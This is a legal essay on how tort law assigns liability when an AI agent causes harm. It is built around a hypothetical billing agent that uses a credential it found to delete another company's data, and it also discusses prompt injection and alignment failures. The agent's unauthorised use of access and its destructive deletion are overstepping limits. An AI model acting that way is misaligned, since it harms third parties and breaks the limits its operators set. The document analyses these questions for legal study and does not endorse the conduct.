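Under the invented figures from the Hand formula, the deployer's confirmation step would stop 90% of these deletions, so its absence probably caused this one. The developer's extra training would stop only 20%. The developer had a duty to do that training, but the chance that it would have saved any given victim is only 20%, and civil courts require more than 50%. All 50 victims in a year could therefore prove that the developer was careless and still lose. Some American courts relax this rule for patients whose doctors deprived them of a chance of a cure, but they have rarely done so outside medicine.

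Unlike a human wrongdoer's decision, an agent's can be rerun as evidence. An engineer can return a model to the moment when it found the credential and run it a hundred times, with and without the precaution. Anthropic did something close to this when it re-ran parts of the Opus 4.7 intrusion with added hints. The 20% figure is an average and may hide large differences between cases. If the retrained model stopped in 70 runs out of 100 where the original always went ahead, the third party would have its proof. But it would need the model and the logs, which the defendants control.

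Sometimes nobody can tell whose model took the step, for instance because a product switches between several developers' models and keeps poor records. Lior's *Holding AI Accountable* (2024) suggests market-share liability for such cases, under which each maker pays in proportion to its sales. Courts devised it for women who had been injured by DES, a drug their mothers took in pregnancy, and who could no longer find out which company had made the pills. Judges have been reluctant to extend it, partly because it assumes that the makers' products are interchangeable. Lior thinks AI models may be similar enough, but in the 2026 incidents even two models from Anthropic reacted quite differently to signs that their targets were real, which suggests that they are not.

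### Harms outside the risk

Open Casebook's *Proximate Cause (Scope of Responsibility)*, a teaching text, gives the example of a driver who carelessly backs into a parked car. The collision makes the car's owner, a leading trauma surgeon, late to the hospital, and a patient dies in the care of less experienced doctors. The driver is a factual cause of the death, but few people would want the driver to pay for it.

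Section 29 of the Restatement (Third) limits liability to harms "that result from the risks that made the actor's conduct tortious". In its example of this risk standard, a hunter hands a loaded shotgun to a child, who drops it and breaks her toe. Giving her the gun was careless because she might shoot someone, so the hunter is not liable for the toe. The Iowa Supreme Court adopted the standard in *Thompson v. Kaczinski* (2009), in an opinion by Justice Hecht. A storm had blown part of a dismantled trampoline onto a road, and a driver swerved and crashed. The court sent the case to trial.

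The drafters also renamed proximate cause "scope of liability". They feared that jurors who hear "proximate" would look for the single cause nearest to the harm in time or place. In a case about an agent, the nearest cause is almost always the agent's own action, so this misunderstanding would help defendants.

Suppose the deployer's only fault in the storage example was failing to cap the agent's spending. Without a cap, the agent worked for hours longer than it should have and came across the credential near the end. A cap would have prevented the deletion. But leaving out a cap is careless because the agent might run up a large bill, so the deployer would not be liable for the data on that ground. The third party has to identify a fault that made this sort of loss more likely.

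The older test is foreseeability. Owen (2009), in the Wake Forest Law Review, cites an English judge who in 1850 ruled out liability for consequences that no reasonable person would expect. Two later cases made the test famous.

In *Palsgraf v. Long Island Railroad* (New York, 1928), railway guards helped a man onto a moving train and knocked a parcel from his arms. The parcel contained fireworks, which exploded, and scales further along the platform fell on Helen Palsgraf. The court rejected her claim by four votes to three. Chief Judge Benjamin Cardozo reasoned that the guards may have been careless with the man's parcel, but nothing about the parcel suggested danger to someone standing well away, so they had breached no duty to her.

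The deployer could similarly argue that it was careless at most towards its user, not towards a company it had never heard of. This argument is weak here because an agent that uses stray credentials endangers whoever owns the accounts those credentials open. It would be stronger against the injured patient in the clinic version of the example.

*The Wagon Mound* (1961) concerns an unexpected kind of harm. Furnace oil carelessly spilled from a ship in Sydney Harbour drifted to a wharf where men were welding, and caught fire. The Privy Council, the London court that then heard appeals from Australia, accepted that the ship's operators could not reasonably have known that this oil would burn on water. They could have foreseen fouled slipways but not a fire, so they were not liable for the fire. A few years later, the owners of two ships damaged in the same fire sued and brought different evidence.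 The court held the operators liable this time because it found that a competent ship's engineer would have recognised a small risk of fire. The outcome in the storage example would likewise depend on what the third party could prove about the deployer's knowledge.

In negligence cases, the two tests usually give the same answer, because the risks that make conduct careless are the foreseeable ones. But they can differ in whether the judge or the jury decides. Cardozo treated foreseeability as part of duty, which is a question for the judge. The Restatement (Third) removed it from duty and left it to the jury, and Iowa has followed this approach. A claimant in such a state has a better chance of reaching trial.

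### Three descriptions of one deletion

Whichever test a court uses, the court has to specify the kind of harm at issue. British courts require the kind of harm to be foreseeable, but not the exact way it happened. Two cases from the 1960s show that this distinction is unstable.

In *Hughes v Lord Advocate* (1963), Post Office workers in Edinburgh left an open manhole unattended, with a tent over it and paraffin lamps around it. Two boys took a lamp to explore. It fell into the hole, the paraffin vaporised and exploded, and one boy was severely burnt. The House of Lords held the defendant liable because a child playing with a paraffin lamp may obviously get burnt, even though nobody could have predicted the explosion.

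In *Doughty v Turner Manufacturing* (1964), a worker knocked an asbestos-cement cover into a vat of extremely hot liquid. The fall caused no harmful splash, but a minute or two later the heat changed the cover chemically, and the liquid erupted and burnt a man standing nearby. The Court of Appeal treated the eruption as a different hazard from a splash, and since nobody had known that the material could react this way, the employer was not liable.

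Both claimants could describe their injuries as "burns from a dangerous object", but only the boy won. The storage example could also be decided either way, depending on how the danger is described. The third party would say that lost data is the obvious danger of an agent that can delete things, and that the stray credential was just an unusual way for it to happen, like the exploding paraffin. The deployer would reply that the obvious danger was the loss of its own user's files, and that breaking into a stranger's account is a separate hazard, like the eruption.

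The table shows the result under three descriptions of the risk, assuming that the deployer was careless.

| The risk, as the court describes it | The deleted data | The clinic's patient |
|---|---|---|
| "Agent causes harm" | Within the risk | Within the risk |
| "Agent misuses a credential it finds" | Within the risk, if the deployer should have known that agents do this | Open to argument |
| "Agent deletes this company's volume" | Outside the risk | Outside the risk |

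The facts are the same in every row, so the outcome depends on the choice of description. Neither the narrowest nor the broadest description can be right as a general rule. The narrowest would excuse every careless defendant, because nobody can foresee an accident down to the name of the victim. The broadest would make a careless deployer liable for anything its agent did, so proximate cause would no longer limit liability.

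Courts have no formula for choosing how to describe the risk. In *Hill v. Damm* (Doyle, 2011), a school bus driver let a 13-year-old girl off at the wrong stop. Her mother had asked for a different stop because a man near the old one had sexually abused the girl. The man arranged her murder. The parents sued the bus company and described the risk as physical harm, but the trial judge threw out their claim, reasoning that the company only had to guard against further abuse. The appeals court held that a jury should decide. Doyle quoted the drafters' admission that some cases require an "evaluative and somewhat arbitrary line".

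A court can make the line less arbitrary by asking what the missing precaution was for. A deployer requires confirmation before a deletion to protect data that somebody wants to keep. Whose data it is and which key opened the account matter little to that purpose. That is a reason to prefer the middle row, or something slightly broader, to "agent causes harm", since nobody installs a deletion check to prevent harm in general. The patient's injury is still hard to place, because a jury could reasonably think that the check also protects people who depend on the data.

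The middle row also depends on timing. Doyle noted, again following the drafters, that earlier incidents can make a previously unforeseeable risk foreseeable. The employer in *Doughty* won because the reaction was unknown, a defense that would not have been available to the next factory that dropped such a cover into a vat. In 2024, a deployer whose agent used a found credential to delete data could plausibly argue that nobody could have expected it, but that argument has been very weak since the PocketOS deletion.

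### The agent's choice as a superseding cause

Unlike the paraffin, the agent could have taken a different step, so the deployer might argue that the agent's choice was a superseding cause, a later act or event that relieves an earlier careless party of liability.

American law tends to reject this argument even when the later act is a person's. Under the Restatement (Second), as Open Casebook explains, someone else's crime or negligence does not cut off liability if it was a foreseeable result of the defendant's negligence, or if its likelihood was the reason the defendant was negligent. The Colorado Supreme Court (2024) recounts that a lower court took a similar approach in a rescuer's lawsuit against a cab company, reasoning that even an intentional crime does not break the causal chain if it was foreseeable and the harm was within the foreseeable risks.

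The Restatement (Third) drops the word "superseding". Its section 34 applies the same limit as section 29 when a force of nature or an independent act also helped to cause the harm. Courts would therefore not need to decide whether an agent's step is more like a burglary or a storm.

*Derdiarian v. Felix Contracting* (New York, 1980) shows how the rule works. A contractor was digging up a street and had protected the site with little more than a wooden barricade. A driver who had neglected to take his epilepsy medicine had a seizure and drove through it. The car struck a worker and threw him into the air, and hot liquid enamel from a kettle splashed over him and set him on fire. The contractor blamed the driver. New York's highest court upheld the contractor's liability, because the weak barrier was careless for the very reason that a car might come through it. The contractor could be liable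 without having foreseen the seizure or the enamel.

The same reasoning applies to the storage example. It is careless to give an agent an open-ended task and unrestricted power to delete because the agent may take a harmful step that nobody asked for. If it does, that step is the risk that made the deployment careless, so it cannot excuse the deployer. The drafters' examples of negligence, which Doyle quotes, include making an instrument available to someone who then uses it to do harm. A deployer that gives an agent more access than the job needs has done much the same.

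This argument also works against the developer, if its fault was failing to train the model not to use credentials that nobody gave it. Whether it works against the user depends on what the user did wrong. A user who left stray credentials where the agent would search took the risk that the agent would use them, but a user whose only fault was a vague instruction mainly risked losing its own useful files. A break-in at another company is arguably outside that second risk.

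The argument assumes that someone should have expected the deviation. If no reasonable deployer would have expected it, reasonable care did not require allowing for it, and the claim fails before a court considers superseding cause. Superseding cause therefore adds less to negligence cases than its name suggests.

Defendants have a stronger argument when a human acts after them. If the deployer's product asked for confirmation and the user clicked "yes" without reading, the deployer could blame the user with some justification. But if the product asks 40 times a day, users will predictably stop reading, and the careless click becomes one of the risks of the design. The deployer's argument is stronger still when a stranger plants a malicious command in a document, because the stranger did wrong deliberately. But this attack, called prompt injection, is well known, and a deployer that took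 no precautions against it would have trouble calling it unforeseeable.

### Foreseeable as a class

Herbosch reports that many scholars believe AI's unpredictability defeats the ordinary rules of causation, but disagrees with them. Lior divides the risks of AI into misuse by people, malfunctions, and alignment failures, in which the system pursues goals other than those people gave it. She thinks misuse and malfunctions raise few problems for proximate cause. A particular alignment failure is extremely hard to foresee, but experts constantly warn that such failures will occur, so she argues that courts should describe the risk in general terms. Companies know that the problem is inherent in the technology and sell it anyway, and a narrower description could let them use the alignment problem to escape liability altogether.

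Her conclusion is sound for many cases, but she defends it too broadly. She uses the thought experiment of an AI that destroys the world to make paperclips as one illustration that catastrophic risks from AI are foreseeable. If that were enough, almost any harm by any AI system would count as foreseeable, and the court would be back in the top row of the table. She is more convincing when she says that a jury need only find a general type of risk that a reasonable person would have taken steps to reduce, because that ties the description to a precaution. Courts also need such general descriptions less than they did in 2024, because the incidents of 2026 put several specific failures on record, including the use of found credentials.

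In *Acting with AI*, Yiheng Yao replies that foreseeability at this level helps show that somebody owed a duty of care but does not divide fault among several parties. In the storage example, the developer, the deployer and a well-informed user could all foresee that agents sometimes go wrong, so a court cannot use that foreseeability to decide how to split the $1,000,000.

The point is correct, but it is a weak objection to Lior because proximate cause was never meant to set percentages. It does show a problem with broad descriptions of what was foreseeable, which distinguish the parties less well than narrower ones. The developer may know from testing that its model uses credentials it finds, and the deployer knows that its product deletes without asking, but an ordinary user may know neither. A court that stops at "alignment failures are foreseeable" leaves out these differences just before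 it has to compare the parties' fault.

In *Fluid Agency in AI Systems*, Mukherjee and Chang (2026) argue more radically that nobody can separate the human and machine contributions, which they call "unmappable". They describe modern agents as stochastic, dynamic and adaptive, meaning that their steps depend partly on chance, change as the user interacts with them, and shift from one setting to another. The user still sets the goal but no longer controls the means, and the developer cannot predict the path. This weakens the two obvious reasons for holding a human responsible, user control and developer foresight. In tort, Mukherjee and Chang would replace inquiries into causation with strict or no-fault liability for whole enterprises or sectors.

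This is persuasive for their main example, a research report in which a person's ideas and an agent's are thoroughly mixed, but less so for a deletion. A decent log would show what the user asked for, where the agent found the credential and when it sent the command, but not why the model was inclined to use the credential, which is a question about training. Repeated test runs can at least show how strong that inclination is and whether a different precaution would have stopped the deletion.

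### What California's AB 316 removes

The California Legislature's *Assembly Bill No. 316* (2025) addresses part of this question by barring defendants from arguing "that the artificial intelligence autonomously caused the harm to the plaintiff". It applies when a claimant alleges that AI caused harm and sues someone who "developed, modified, or used" it, so it covers the developer, the deployer and the user. The bill added section 1714.46 to the state's Civil Code, and EPIC, a privacy group, gives its effective date as 1 January 2026.

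The next subsection still allows defendants to raise any other affirmative defence, "including evidence relevant to causation or foreseeability", and to present evidence of the comparative fault of any other person or entity.

The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *AB 316* (2025) analysed the bill in May, before that subsection was added. The committee's staff quoted a colleague's view that the bill would stop defendants from arguing that an AI had acted unforeseeably. Industry groups feared that courts might exclude any evidence about an AI system, even evidence relevant to causation or other parties' fault. According to the California Senate Rules Committee's *AB 316* (2025), amendments of 2 September clarified which defences and evidence remained available. The view quoted in May is therefore a poor guide to the enacted law, which expressly lets defendants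 raise foreseeability.

In the storage example, the deployer could no longer argue in a Californian court that it is not responsible because the agent decided by itself to use the credential. This seems to rule out the agent's own choice as a superseding cause, and an analysis written for the California Legislature connects the bill to defences based on independent causes. The deployer could still argue that no reasonable firm would have expected a billing agent to open another company's account. Both arguments rest on the same facts, so a competent lawyer would make the permitted one, and judges will have to decide when a claim of unforeseeability is really the barred defence reworded.

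The deployer could also blame the developer for hiding the model's weaknesses, the user for leaving the credential accessible, or the third party for keeping no backup. It presumably could not argue that the agent shares the fault, since the subsection refers to persons and entities. The third party would still have to prove duty, carelessness and causation. The Assembly committee's staff stressed that the bill did not change the basis of liability and removed only a "theoretical defense".

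The Senate's analysts likewise knew of no defendant who had used the defence successfully, but they found one that had tried. Air Canada told a tribunal in British Columbia that its chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions, and the tribunal ordered the airline to pay a misinformed customer $812.02. Judging by its record in court, the defence that California abolished did little to help defendants, though it might have been more persuasive to a jury.

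### How ordinary people assign causation

*Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment* (Carro and Lagnado, 2026) reports five online experiments on how people divide responsibility, with about 690 participants from the United Kingdom and the United States. Everyone read about the hacking of hundreds of bank accounts, which an AI system carried out in all but one experiment. They rated each party from 0 to 100 on how far it caused the loss, how much it was to blame and how well it could foresee the outcome. They also judged how likely the loss would have been without each party's contribution. The scenarios differed in what the user had asked for and who else was involved. The table gives the average ratings for causation.

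| Scenario | People | AI | User | Developer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| User asks for money quickly; AI decides to hack | 50 | 80 | 42 | Absent |
| The same, but the user wants to fund a political campaign | 56 | 80 | 51 | Absent |
| User orders the hack, again for a campaign | 54 | 62 | 82 | Absent |
| User mentions the campaign; AI sets its own goal and hacks | 52 | 78 | 48 | Absent |
| User asks for money and leaves the AI unsupervised; developer tested too little | 78 | 73 | 38 | Close to the AI |
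| User orders the hack; developer knew the AI could help attack banks | 81 | 54 | 86 | 78 |
| User asks for money; AI consists of a language model and a tool that acts | 80 | Model 69, tool 78 | 25 | Absent |

The scenario in the top row most resembles the storage example, since the user set a harmless goal and the AI chose a criminal means. Participants rated the AI as far more of a cause than the user. The effect size (the average gap divided by the spread of the answers) was 0.78, just under the 0.8 that researchers conventionally call large. The gap for blame was nearly as big (0.66). When the user ordered the hack, participants rated the user as more of a cause than the AI, with an effect size of 0.52. Whether the AI chose only the means or the goal as well made no significant difference.

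However, people do not treat an AI quite like a person. In another experiment, the AI suggested making money and a human decided to hack the banks. Participants rated the human hacker 93 for causation, compared with 80 for an AI that had made the same choice (effect size 0.73).

The developer scored highly despite being furthest from the hack. When the user ordered the crime and the developer had released the system despite its test results, their causation scores did not differ significantly in statistical terms. Participants rated the developer as better able to foresee the outcome, with a score of 81 against the user's 71. Carro and Lagnado suggest participants may have meant that the developer should have expected some kind of harm, not this particular hack. If so, ordinary people already judge developers at something like the level of generality that Lior recommends.

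They also conclude that bringing in the developer reduces the user's responsibility, but the evidence for this is weaker than it looks. The user's rating falls from 51 to 38, but the 51 comes from a version in which the user wanted money for a political campaign, and the version with the developer leaves that out. Without the campaign or the developer, the user scored 42, so much of the fall may be unrelated to the developer. The drop to 25 when the AI became a model and a separate tool is harder to explain away, although it too compares different groups of people. It suggests that a user on trial could reduce their share of the blame by describing the system as many parts made by many companies.

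These findings do not predict verdicts, because the participants heard no lawyers, received no instructions on the law and did not deliberate. They could also give every party a rating of 100, while a jury that divides fault must assign shares that total 100 percent. No scenario included a deployer, the most likely defendant in the storage example. Every developer in the scenarios had done something plainly wrong, so the ratings do not show that jurors would blame a careful developer.

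The clearest finding is that people see an AI as the main cause of harm when it picks the harmful means. This is awkward for claimants because the AI cannot pay damages, and a juror who thinks this way may be receptive to a deployer's argument that the agent acted on its own. That argument has usually failed before judges and tribunals, but outside California a defendant may still be able to make it to a jury.

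## Intended use, foreseeable misuse and product defects

The deployer in the storage example can also argue that nobody sold the agent for opening other companies' accounts. Carmakers used a similar argument in the 1960s, when people hurt in crashes began to sue over the design of their cars. For a time, some courts agreed that a manufacturer only had to make its product safe for its intended purpose.

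### From intended purpose to foreseeable use

Roy Evans was driving a 1961 Chevrolet station wagon across an intersection when another car hit it from the left. The side of the wagon collapsed and killed him. The wagon's X-shaped frame had no steel rails along the sides, and a rival manufacturer was advertising a frame with them. Evans's widow sued, and in *Evans v. General Motors Corporation* (1966) the Seventh Circuit, a federal appeals court, upheld the dismissal of her claim. The majority accepted that General Motors could foresee collisions but held that a car's intended purpose "does not include its participation in collisions". It added that the company also knew people sometimes drive into water, but nobody expected it to fit pontoons. Judge Kiley dissented. Because more than 45,000 people were dying on American roads each year, he thought a carmaker owed buyers reasonable protection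 against predictable accidents that a careful driver could not avoid.

A year later, in *Schemel v. General Motors Corporation*, the same court relied on *Evans* to reject the claim of a man injured by a speeding driver.

The Eighth Circuit reached the opposite conclusion in *Larsen v. General Motors Corporation* (1968). Erling Larsen's Chevrolet Corvair had crashed head-on, and the impact drove the steering mechanism back into his head. General Motors again argued that crashing was not an intended use of its cars. The court called this reading of intended use "much too narrow and unrealistic". It reasoned that people use cars on roads, where crashes are a statistical certainty, and cited an estimate that between a quarter and two-thirds of all cars are at some time in an accident that injures or kills someone. The carmaker therefore had to take reasonable care to limit injuries in a crash,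 but it did not have to build an accident-proof car. Most courts followed *Larsen*, and in *Huff v. White Motor Corp* (1977) the Seventh Circuit overruled its own decision in *Evans*.

Courts have since also applied foreseeability to deliberate misuse. In the Supreme Court of Georgia's *Maynard et al. v. Snapchat, Inc* (2022), Christal McGee had been driving at 107 miles per hour while using Snapchat's Speed Filter, which records the user's speed on a photo or video. She hit Wentworth Maynard's car and severely injured him. The lower courts dismissed his claim against the app's maker, Snap, and the Court of Appeals reasoned that a manufacturer owes no design duty to people hurt by someone else's intentional misuse. The Supreme Court reversed, holding that a manufacturer must take reasonable care to reduce reasonably foreseeable risks and that Georgia law has no blanket exception for misuse.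 How someone was using the product matters as evidence of what the maker could foresee. The ruling only allowed the case to continue, and Chambers' *Product Liability and Safety* (2026) describes it as apparently ongoing.

### When the product departs from the task

In all of these cases, the trouble began with a person or another vehicle. In the storage example, by contrast, the user asked for a lower bill, which is what the deployer sold the agent to deliver, and the agent departed from the task. A test of whether the user departed from the intended use would therefore show no misuse.

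Even *Evans* does not support a deployer who argues that the agent's purpose is to cut bills and that break-ins, though foreseeable, are no part of that purpose. The Seventh Circuit distinguished older cases about a car wheel that collapsed and a grandstand that fell under a spectator, because those products were "unfit for their intended use" and that unfitness caused the injuries. An agent that deletes a stranger's data in the middle of a billing job is more like the collapsing wheel than like a car that another car hits. The deployer's position is worse under *Larsen*, because on the invented figures the developer should expect 50 such deletions a year and can hardly claim that they fall outside the model's normal use.

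Now suppose the deployer's usage policy forbids running the agent unattended on live systems, and the user leaves it running overnight. This time the user has breached the policy, which is easy to foresee because much of an agent's value lies in working while its user does something else. The breach must also have contributed to the loss. If the policy banned gambling businesses and the user ran a casino, that breach would not have contributed to the deletion.

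A user who orders the break-in is misusing the product in the full sense. In a pending lawsuit over the April 2025 shooting at Florida State University, a victim's widow alleges this kind of misuse, claiming that ChatGPT helped the gunman plan the attack. OpenAI replies that it could not have known what he was planning, according to Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*. Under Georgia's approach, a claimant would have to show that the company could reasonably foresee this kind of risk, not that it knew about this particular plan, but the Florida court does not have to follow Georgia.

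In a third variation, the developer supplies its model with software that holds every deletion for confirmation, and the deployer removes that software because customers find it slow. Two New York cases about industrial machines suggest how a court might treat the developer. In *Robinson v. Reed-Prentice* (1980), a factory had cut a hole in the safety gate of a plastic-moulding machine, and a worker injured his hand. The state's highest court held that the manufacturer was not liable for the design, even though it knew what its customer was doing. In *Lopez v. Precision Papers* (1986), the same court allowed a claim over a forklift with a removable overhead guard, because a jury might find that the maker had deliberately built the forklift for use without the guard. A developer that gives deployers a setting to turn confirmation off is in much the same position as the forklift maker. If the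 deployer had to defeat a technical lock, the developer could rely on *Robinson*. The deployer has no such defence either way, since it chose to sell the agent without the safeguard.

### Usage policies and warnings

Snap prohibited illegal use of the app in its terms of use and told people in a pop-up message not to "Snap and drive". The trial judge thought McGee's disregard of both had broken the chain of causation. The Supreme Court of Georgia sent the case back without settling causation, but it reversed the ruling on duty, holding that the Maynards had alleged enough to establish a duty despite the terms and the message. It counted the message among the allegations suggesting that Snap could foresee the danger.

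A prohibition can become evidence against the company that wrote it. If a deployer tells users in its policy to keep spare credentials away from the agent, a third party harmed by the agent will say the deployer knew what the agent might do with them.

AI companies still appeal to intended purpose. In *the warning label*, scenarica reports that an OpenAI spokesperson responded to a lawsuit over medical advice by saying the company had never designed ChatGPT to replace a healthcare provider, and by pointing to a warning in its terms of service. The warning might help against a user who ignored it, but it would do little against a third party, who had no chance to act on it.

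The two Restatements also treat warnings differently. Under a comment in the Second, a seller may assume that people will read and heed an adequate warning. Under the Third, a warning does not excuse a maker that could reasonably have adopted a safer design. The Third's position makes more sense for agents, because a user who has read every warning still cannot predict which step the agent will take next.

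A policy deserves more weight when its reader can act to reduce the danger. Suppose the developer tells deployers in plain terms that its model tends to use credentials it finds, and that they should restrict the model's permissions. A professional software company can use that information to build a safer product. The developer would have a serious defence, at least if it had no easy way to fix the model itself. A deployer that ignored the advice would be in a weaker position than if it had never been warned.

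### Two tests for a defective design

Some courts ask whether a product was as safe as an ordinary consumer would expect. *AI Companies Could Be Liable for Violence Inspired by Their Chatbots* (2026) explains that the parents of a 16-year-old who died by suicide rely on this test against ChatGPT in *Raine v. OpenAI*, a California case. California limits the test to failures that ordinary people can judge from everyday experience, without experts comparing designs. The third party starts with a good argument, since few people would expect a billing agent to open a stranger's account. But as agents do this more often and the press reports it more, consumers will expect less safety, so the flaw could stop counting as a defect.

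Most courts, at least for complicated products, use a risk-utility test, which compares the danger of the design with the cost and drawbacks of a safer one. The Restatement (Third) normally requires the claimant to identify a reasonable alternative design. The Supreme Court of Georgia lists more than a dozen factors, including the product's usefulness, the likelihood and severity of the harm, whether the user could avoid it, and the cost of a safer version. Georgia applies the same analysis whether the claimant pleads negligence or strict liability, so the result should usually resemble that of the Hand formula.

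California's risk-benefit test is more favorable to claimants. Since *Barker v. Lull Engineering* (1978), a claimant only has to show that the design caused the injury, and the manufacturer then has to prove that the benefits outweigh the risks. This burden of proof could decide a case about a trained model, because the developer has nearly all the evidence about how it trained the model and what else it could have done.

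A claimant might try to avoid the comparison by alleging a manufacturing defect, which exists when an item departs from its maker's own design. Reasonable care is no defence. Some developers publish documents describing how their models should behave, and a model that breaks into accounts plainly departs from them. However, courts developed this rule for cases such as one bad bottle in a batch. Every copy of a model has the same flaw, so a judge would probably treat it as part of the design.

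### Proving that a safer model was possible

The third party can easily describe two alternatives to the deployer's product that software companies already build: an agent that waits for confirmation before it deletes anything, or one whose credentials give it access only to its user's storage.

Design defects are harder to assess in a model because nobody designed the behaviour at issue. The developer chose the training data, rewards and tests, and the model's tendency to use credentials it happens to find resulted from that process. An alternative design would be a different training process, or the same model with a filter around it.

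The third party could run the same job on an earlier version or a competitor's model to show that it leaves the credential alone. The majority in *Evans* refused to infer a duty from competitors' side rails, but courts now commonly accept a competitor's design as evidence of what was feasible. The best evidence may be a safeguard that the developer already sells. Anthropic, for example, would struggle to argue that its own hacking filters are impractical. A later, safer model is harder to use, because federal evidence rules bar claimants from using a repair made after the accident to prove a defect. Claimants may still use the repair to show that a safer design was feasible if the defendant disputes feasibility.

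Under the Restatement (Third), the claimant does not have to build a prototype if an expert can testify that the alternative was practical. This matters because training a leading model from scratch would cost far more than the $1,000,000 at stake. But an expert who has not seen the developer's training records can say little about what a change in training would have achieved. The third party would need a court order for those records, and probably for supervised access to the model.

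The alternative also has to be reasonable for everyone else who uses the model. In the invented figures, the developer's extra training saves $7 million a year more than it costs. Suppose it also makes the model refuse some legitimate jobs, and each refusal loses a user an hour of work, worth $60. The training would still be worthwhile unless the model wrongly refused more than about 117,000 of its 5 million jobs, or one in 43. A developer could reasonably defend its existing design with measurements showing that the safer model wrongly refused far more jobs than that, but a general complaint that safety makes models less useful would not be enough.

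Another difficulty is that American product liability usually judges a product as it was when the maker sold it. UIC Law Library's *AI as a Product* warns that a chatbot that was safe at launch may become harmful after taking in new data. Most language models do not retrain themselves while in use, but an agent can store notes from earlier jobs, and its deployer can change its tools. Updates can also help the claimant, because the company decides on each release with whatever it has learned by then. The Maynards alleged that Snap kept releasing new versions of its app, and the Georgia court thought this might let them show that Snap had continued developing it after learning how drivers used the filter.

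### Inferring a defect from the accident

Sometimes a claimant does not have to prove that an alternative design was available. Under the malfunction rule in Section 3 of the Restatement (Third) on products liability, a jury may infer a defect without proof of what it was if the accident was of a kind that ordinarily results from a defect and was not solely due to other causes. One of the drafters' illustrations is a new blender that shatters while its owner is making a milkshake. In 2013 a federal judge in California used similar reasoning to let a lawsuit proceed over a Toyota Camry that had allegedly accelerated by itself, although the claimant's experts could not identify the exact software fault. The AI LEAD Act, a Senate bill, would allow the same inference for AI systems, according to Leake Andersson's *Product Liability Claims Against AI Developers*.

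The drafters had in mind products that fail to perform their "manifestly intended function". The victim can therefore rely on intended use here, because a storage agent that deletes a stranger's files is clearly not working properly.

The third party still has to rule out other explanations, such as that the user told the agent to use any key it could find or that a stranger planted a command in a file. A complete log could do this. Without one, the third party's case would be weaker, because the third party has the burden of proof. The developer would also argue that every language model makes some mistakes, so one bad run in 100,000 does not show that a better design existed. A blender's maker could say the same about a blender that shatters, but it could also point to thousands of blenders of the same design that work and concede that this one was faulty. The developer can't do that, because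 the model is the same in the bad run as in the good ones. Judges who see the rule mainly as a way to prove manufacturing defects may therefore hesitate to apply it to a model. They should have less trouble when the failure is flagrant and the log shows that the user asked for nothing unusual.

### Whether an agent is a product

All of this applies only if the agent is a product. The Restatement (Third) defines a product as tangible personal property distributed commercially, and includes other things whose distribution and use are sufficiently similar. Courts have often treated software as a service, and OpenAI wants them to keep doing so. The National Law Review reports that the company's filings in a group of California cases describe ChatGPT as a "software based service".

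The leading decision against this view is *Garcia v. Character Technologies*. Megan Garcia's 14-year-old son, Sewell Setzer, killed himself after long exchanges with a chatbot playing a character from *Game of Thrones*. She sued the company that ran the chatbot, its founders and Google. In May 2025, Anne Conway, a federal judge in central Florida, allowed most of the claims to proceed. *New Trends in Potential Liabilities of Generative AI Developers and Providers* (Rinkerman, 2026) summarises the ruling as treating the app as a product to the extent that the claims arose from defects in the app and not from the ideas or expressions within it. Missing age checks counted as a defect in the app for this purpose. The judge drew partly on a Florida case about a Lyft driver whose app had allegedly distracted him before a crash.

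Judge Conway also allowed a claim against Google as the maker of a component. A supplier is liable if its component was defective and caused the harm. It can also be liable for a sound component if it took a substantial part in building that component into a product and the combination was defective. In the storage example, the model is a component of the deployer's agent. A developer that only sold access to its model could deny any part in the deployer's design, but it would still have to answer the allegation that the model was defective when supplied.

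*Garcia* is weaker authority than its fame suggests. The judge had to assume that the allegations were true, and in July 2025 she refused to let the defendants appeal at that stage. Nolan (2026) reports in *Google and Character.AI agree to settle lawsuits over teen suicides* that the companies agreed in principle in January 2026 to settle several cases. According to JURIST's *Google and Character.AI agree to settle lawsuit linked to teen suicide* (2026), the court then dismissed Garcia's suit and gave the parties 90 days to complete the settlement or reopen the case. No appeals court reviewed the ruling, and other judges are free to disagree with it.

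Its reasoning nevertheless suits agents better than chatbots. The hard part in *Garcia* was separating the app's design from the words that hurt the boy. Law360's *Widow Says Free Speech Can't Shield OpenAI In Shooting Suit* reports that the parties in the Florida State case are now arguing over the First Amendment. Deleting a storage volume conveys no idea, so a deployer would struggle to present the deletion as speech.

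Gabison and Xian (2025) give autonomy too much weight in *Inherent and emergent liability issues in LLM-based agentic systems* when they argue that agents move closer to services as they become more autonomous, and that negligence may then suit them better. Courts apply negligence to lawyers and surgeons because a professional exercises judgement for a particular client. Nobody at the deployer exercises judgement over an individual storage job, and the deployer sells the same agent to thousands of customers. An agent that a consultant builds and supervises for one client, however, could reasonably count as a service. Whether the agent is a product or a service also matters less when claimants plead negligent design, as the Maynards did, because service providers have to take reasonable care too.

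In *Untangling AI Liability* (2026), Kenneth Abraham and Catherine Sharkey argue that the opacity of AI is a smaller obstacle than many scholars believe, because tests of reasonable conduct and defective design do not require a court to know how a system reached its decision. They consider the choice between uniform and varied rules a harder problem. Tort law spent centuries moving from many special rules towards one general standard of care, but they expect that treating all AI as a product, or all of it as a service, will usually be unworkable. They would apply negligence, product liability, strict liability or rules made by legislatures, depending on the use and the type of harm.

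Classifying systems by use is sensible for a self-driving car and a chatbot, which do different things and hurt people in different ways. A general-purpose agent is harder to classify this way, since the same one may tidy files and book gym classes. Sorting cases by the type of harm would work better. American law already does this to some extent, although the results do not always favor victims.

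### Lost data and the economic-loss rule

Even if the agent is a defective product, the third party's claim may fail if its loss is only financial. Under the economic-loss rule, tort law generally does not compensate financial loss unless it results from injury to the claimant's person or property.

One purpose of the economic loss rule is to keep tort claims out of disputes that belong to contract law. In *East River Steamship v. Transamerica Delaval* (1986), faulty turbines on several supertankers had damaged only themselves, and the Supreme Court refused to allow a tort claim against their maker. Another purpose is to prevent one accident from producing an open-ended chain of claims. In *Robins Dry Dock v. Flint* (1927), a dry dock damaged a ship's propeller, and the company that had chartered the ship could not recover for the two weeks it could not use the ship.

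The third party's claim therefore depends on whether data is property. If it is, the $1,000,000 loss follows from property damage and the third party can sue for it; otherwise the loss is purely financial. American courts have disagreed, often in disputes over insurance policies. A federal court in Arizona decided in 2000 that a company had suffered physical damage when a power cut wiped information from its computers. Three years later, a federal appeals court held in a case about America Online that data and software were not tangible property. The third party's best precedent may be *Thyroff v. Nationwide Mutual Insurance* (2007), in which New York's highest court allowed a claim for wrongfully taking electronic records because it saw no good reason to treat them differently from paper ones. But that claim requires an intentional act, and a New York court could accept that electronic records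 are property without extending the ruling to accidents.

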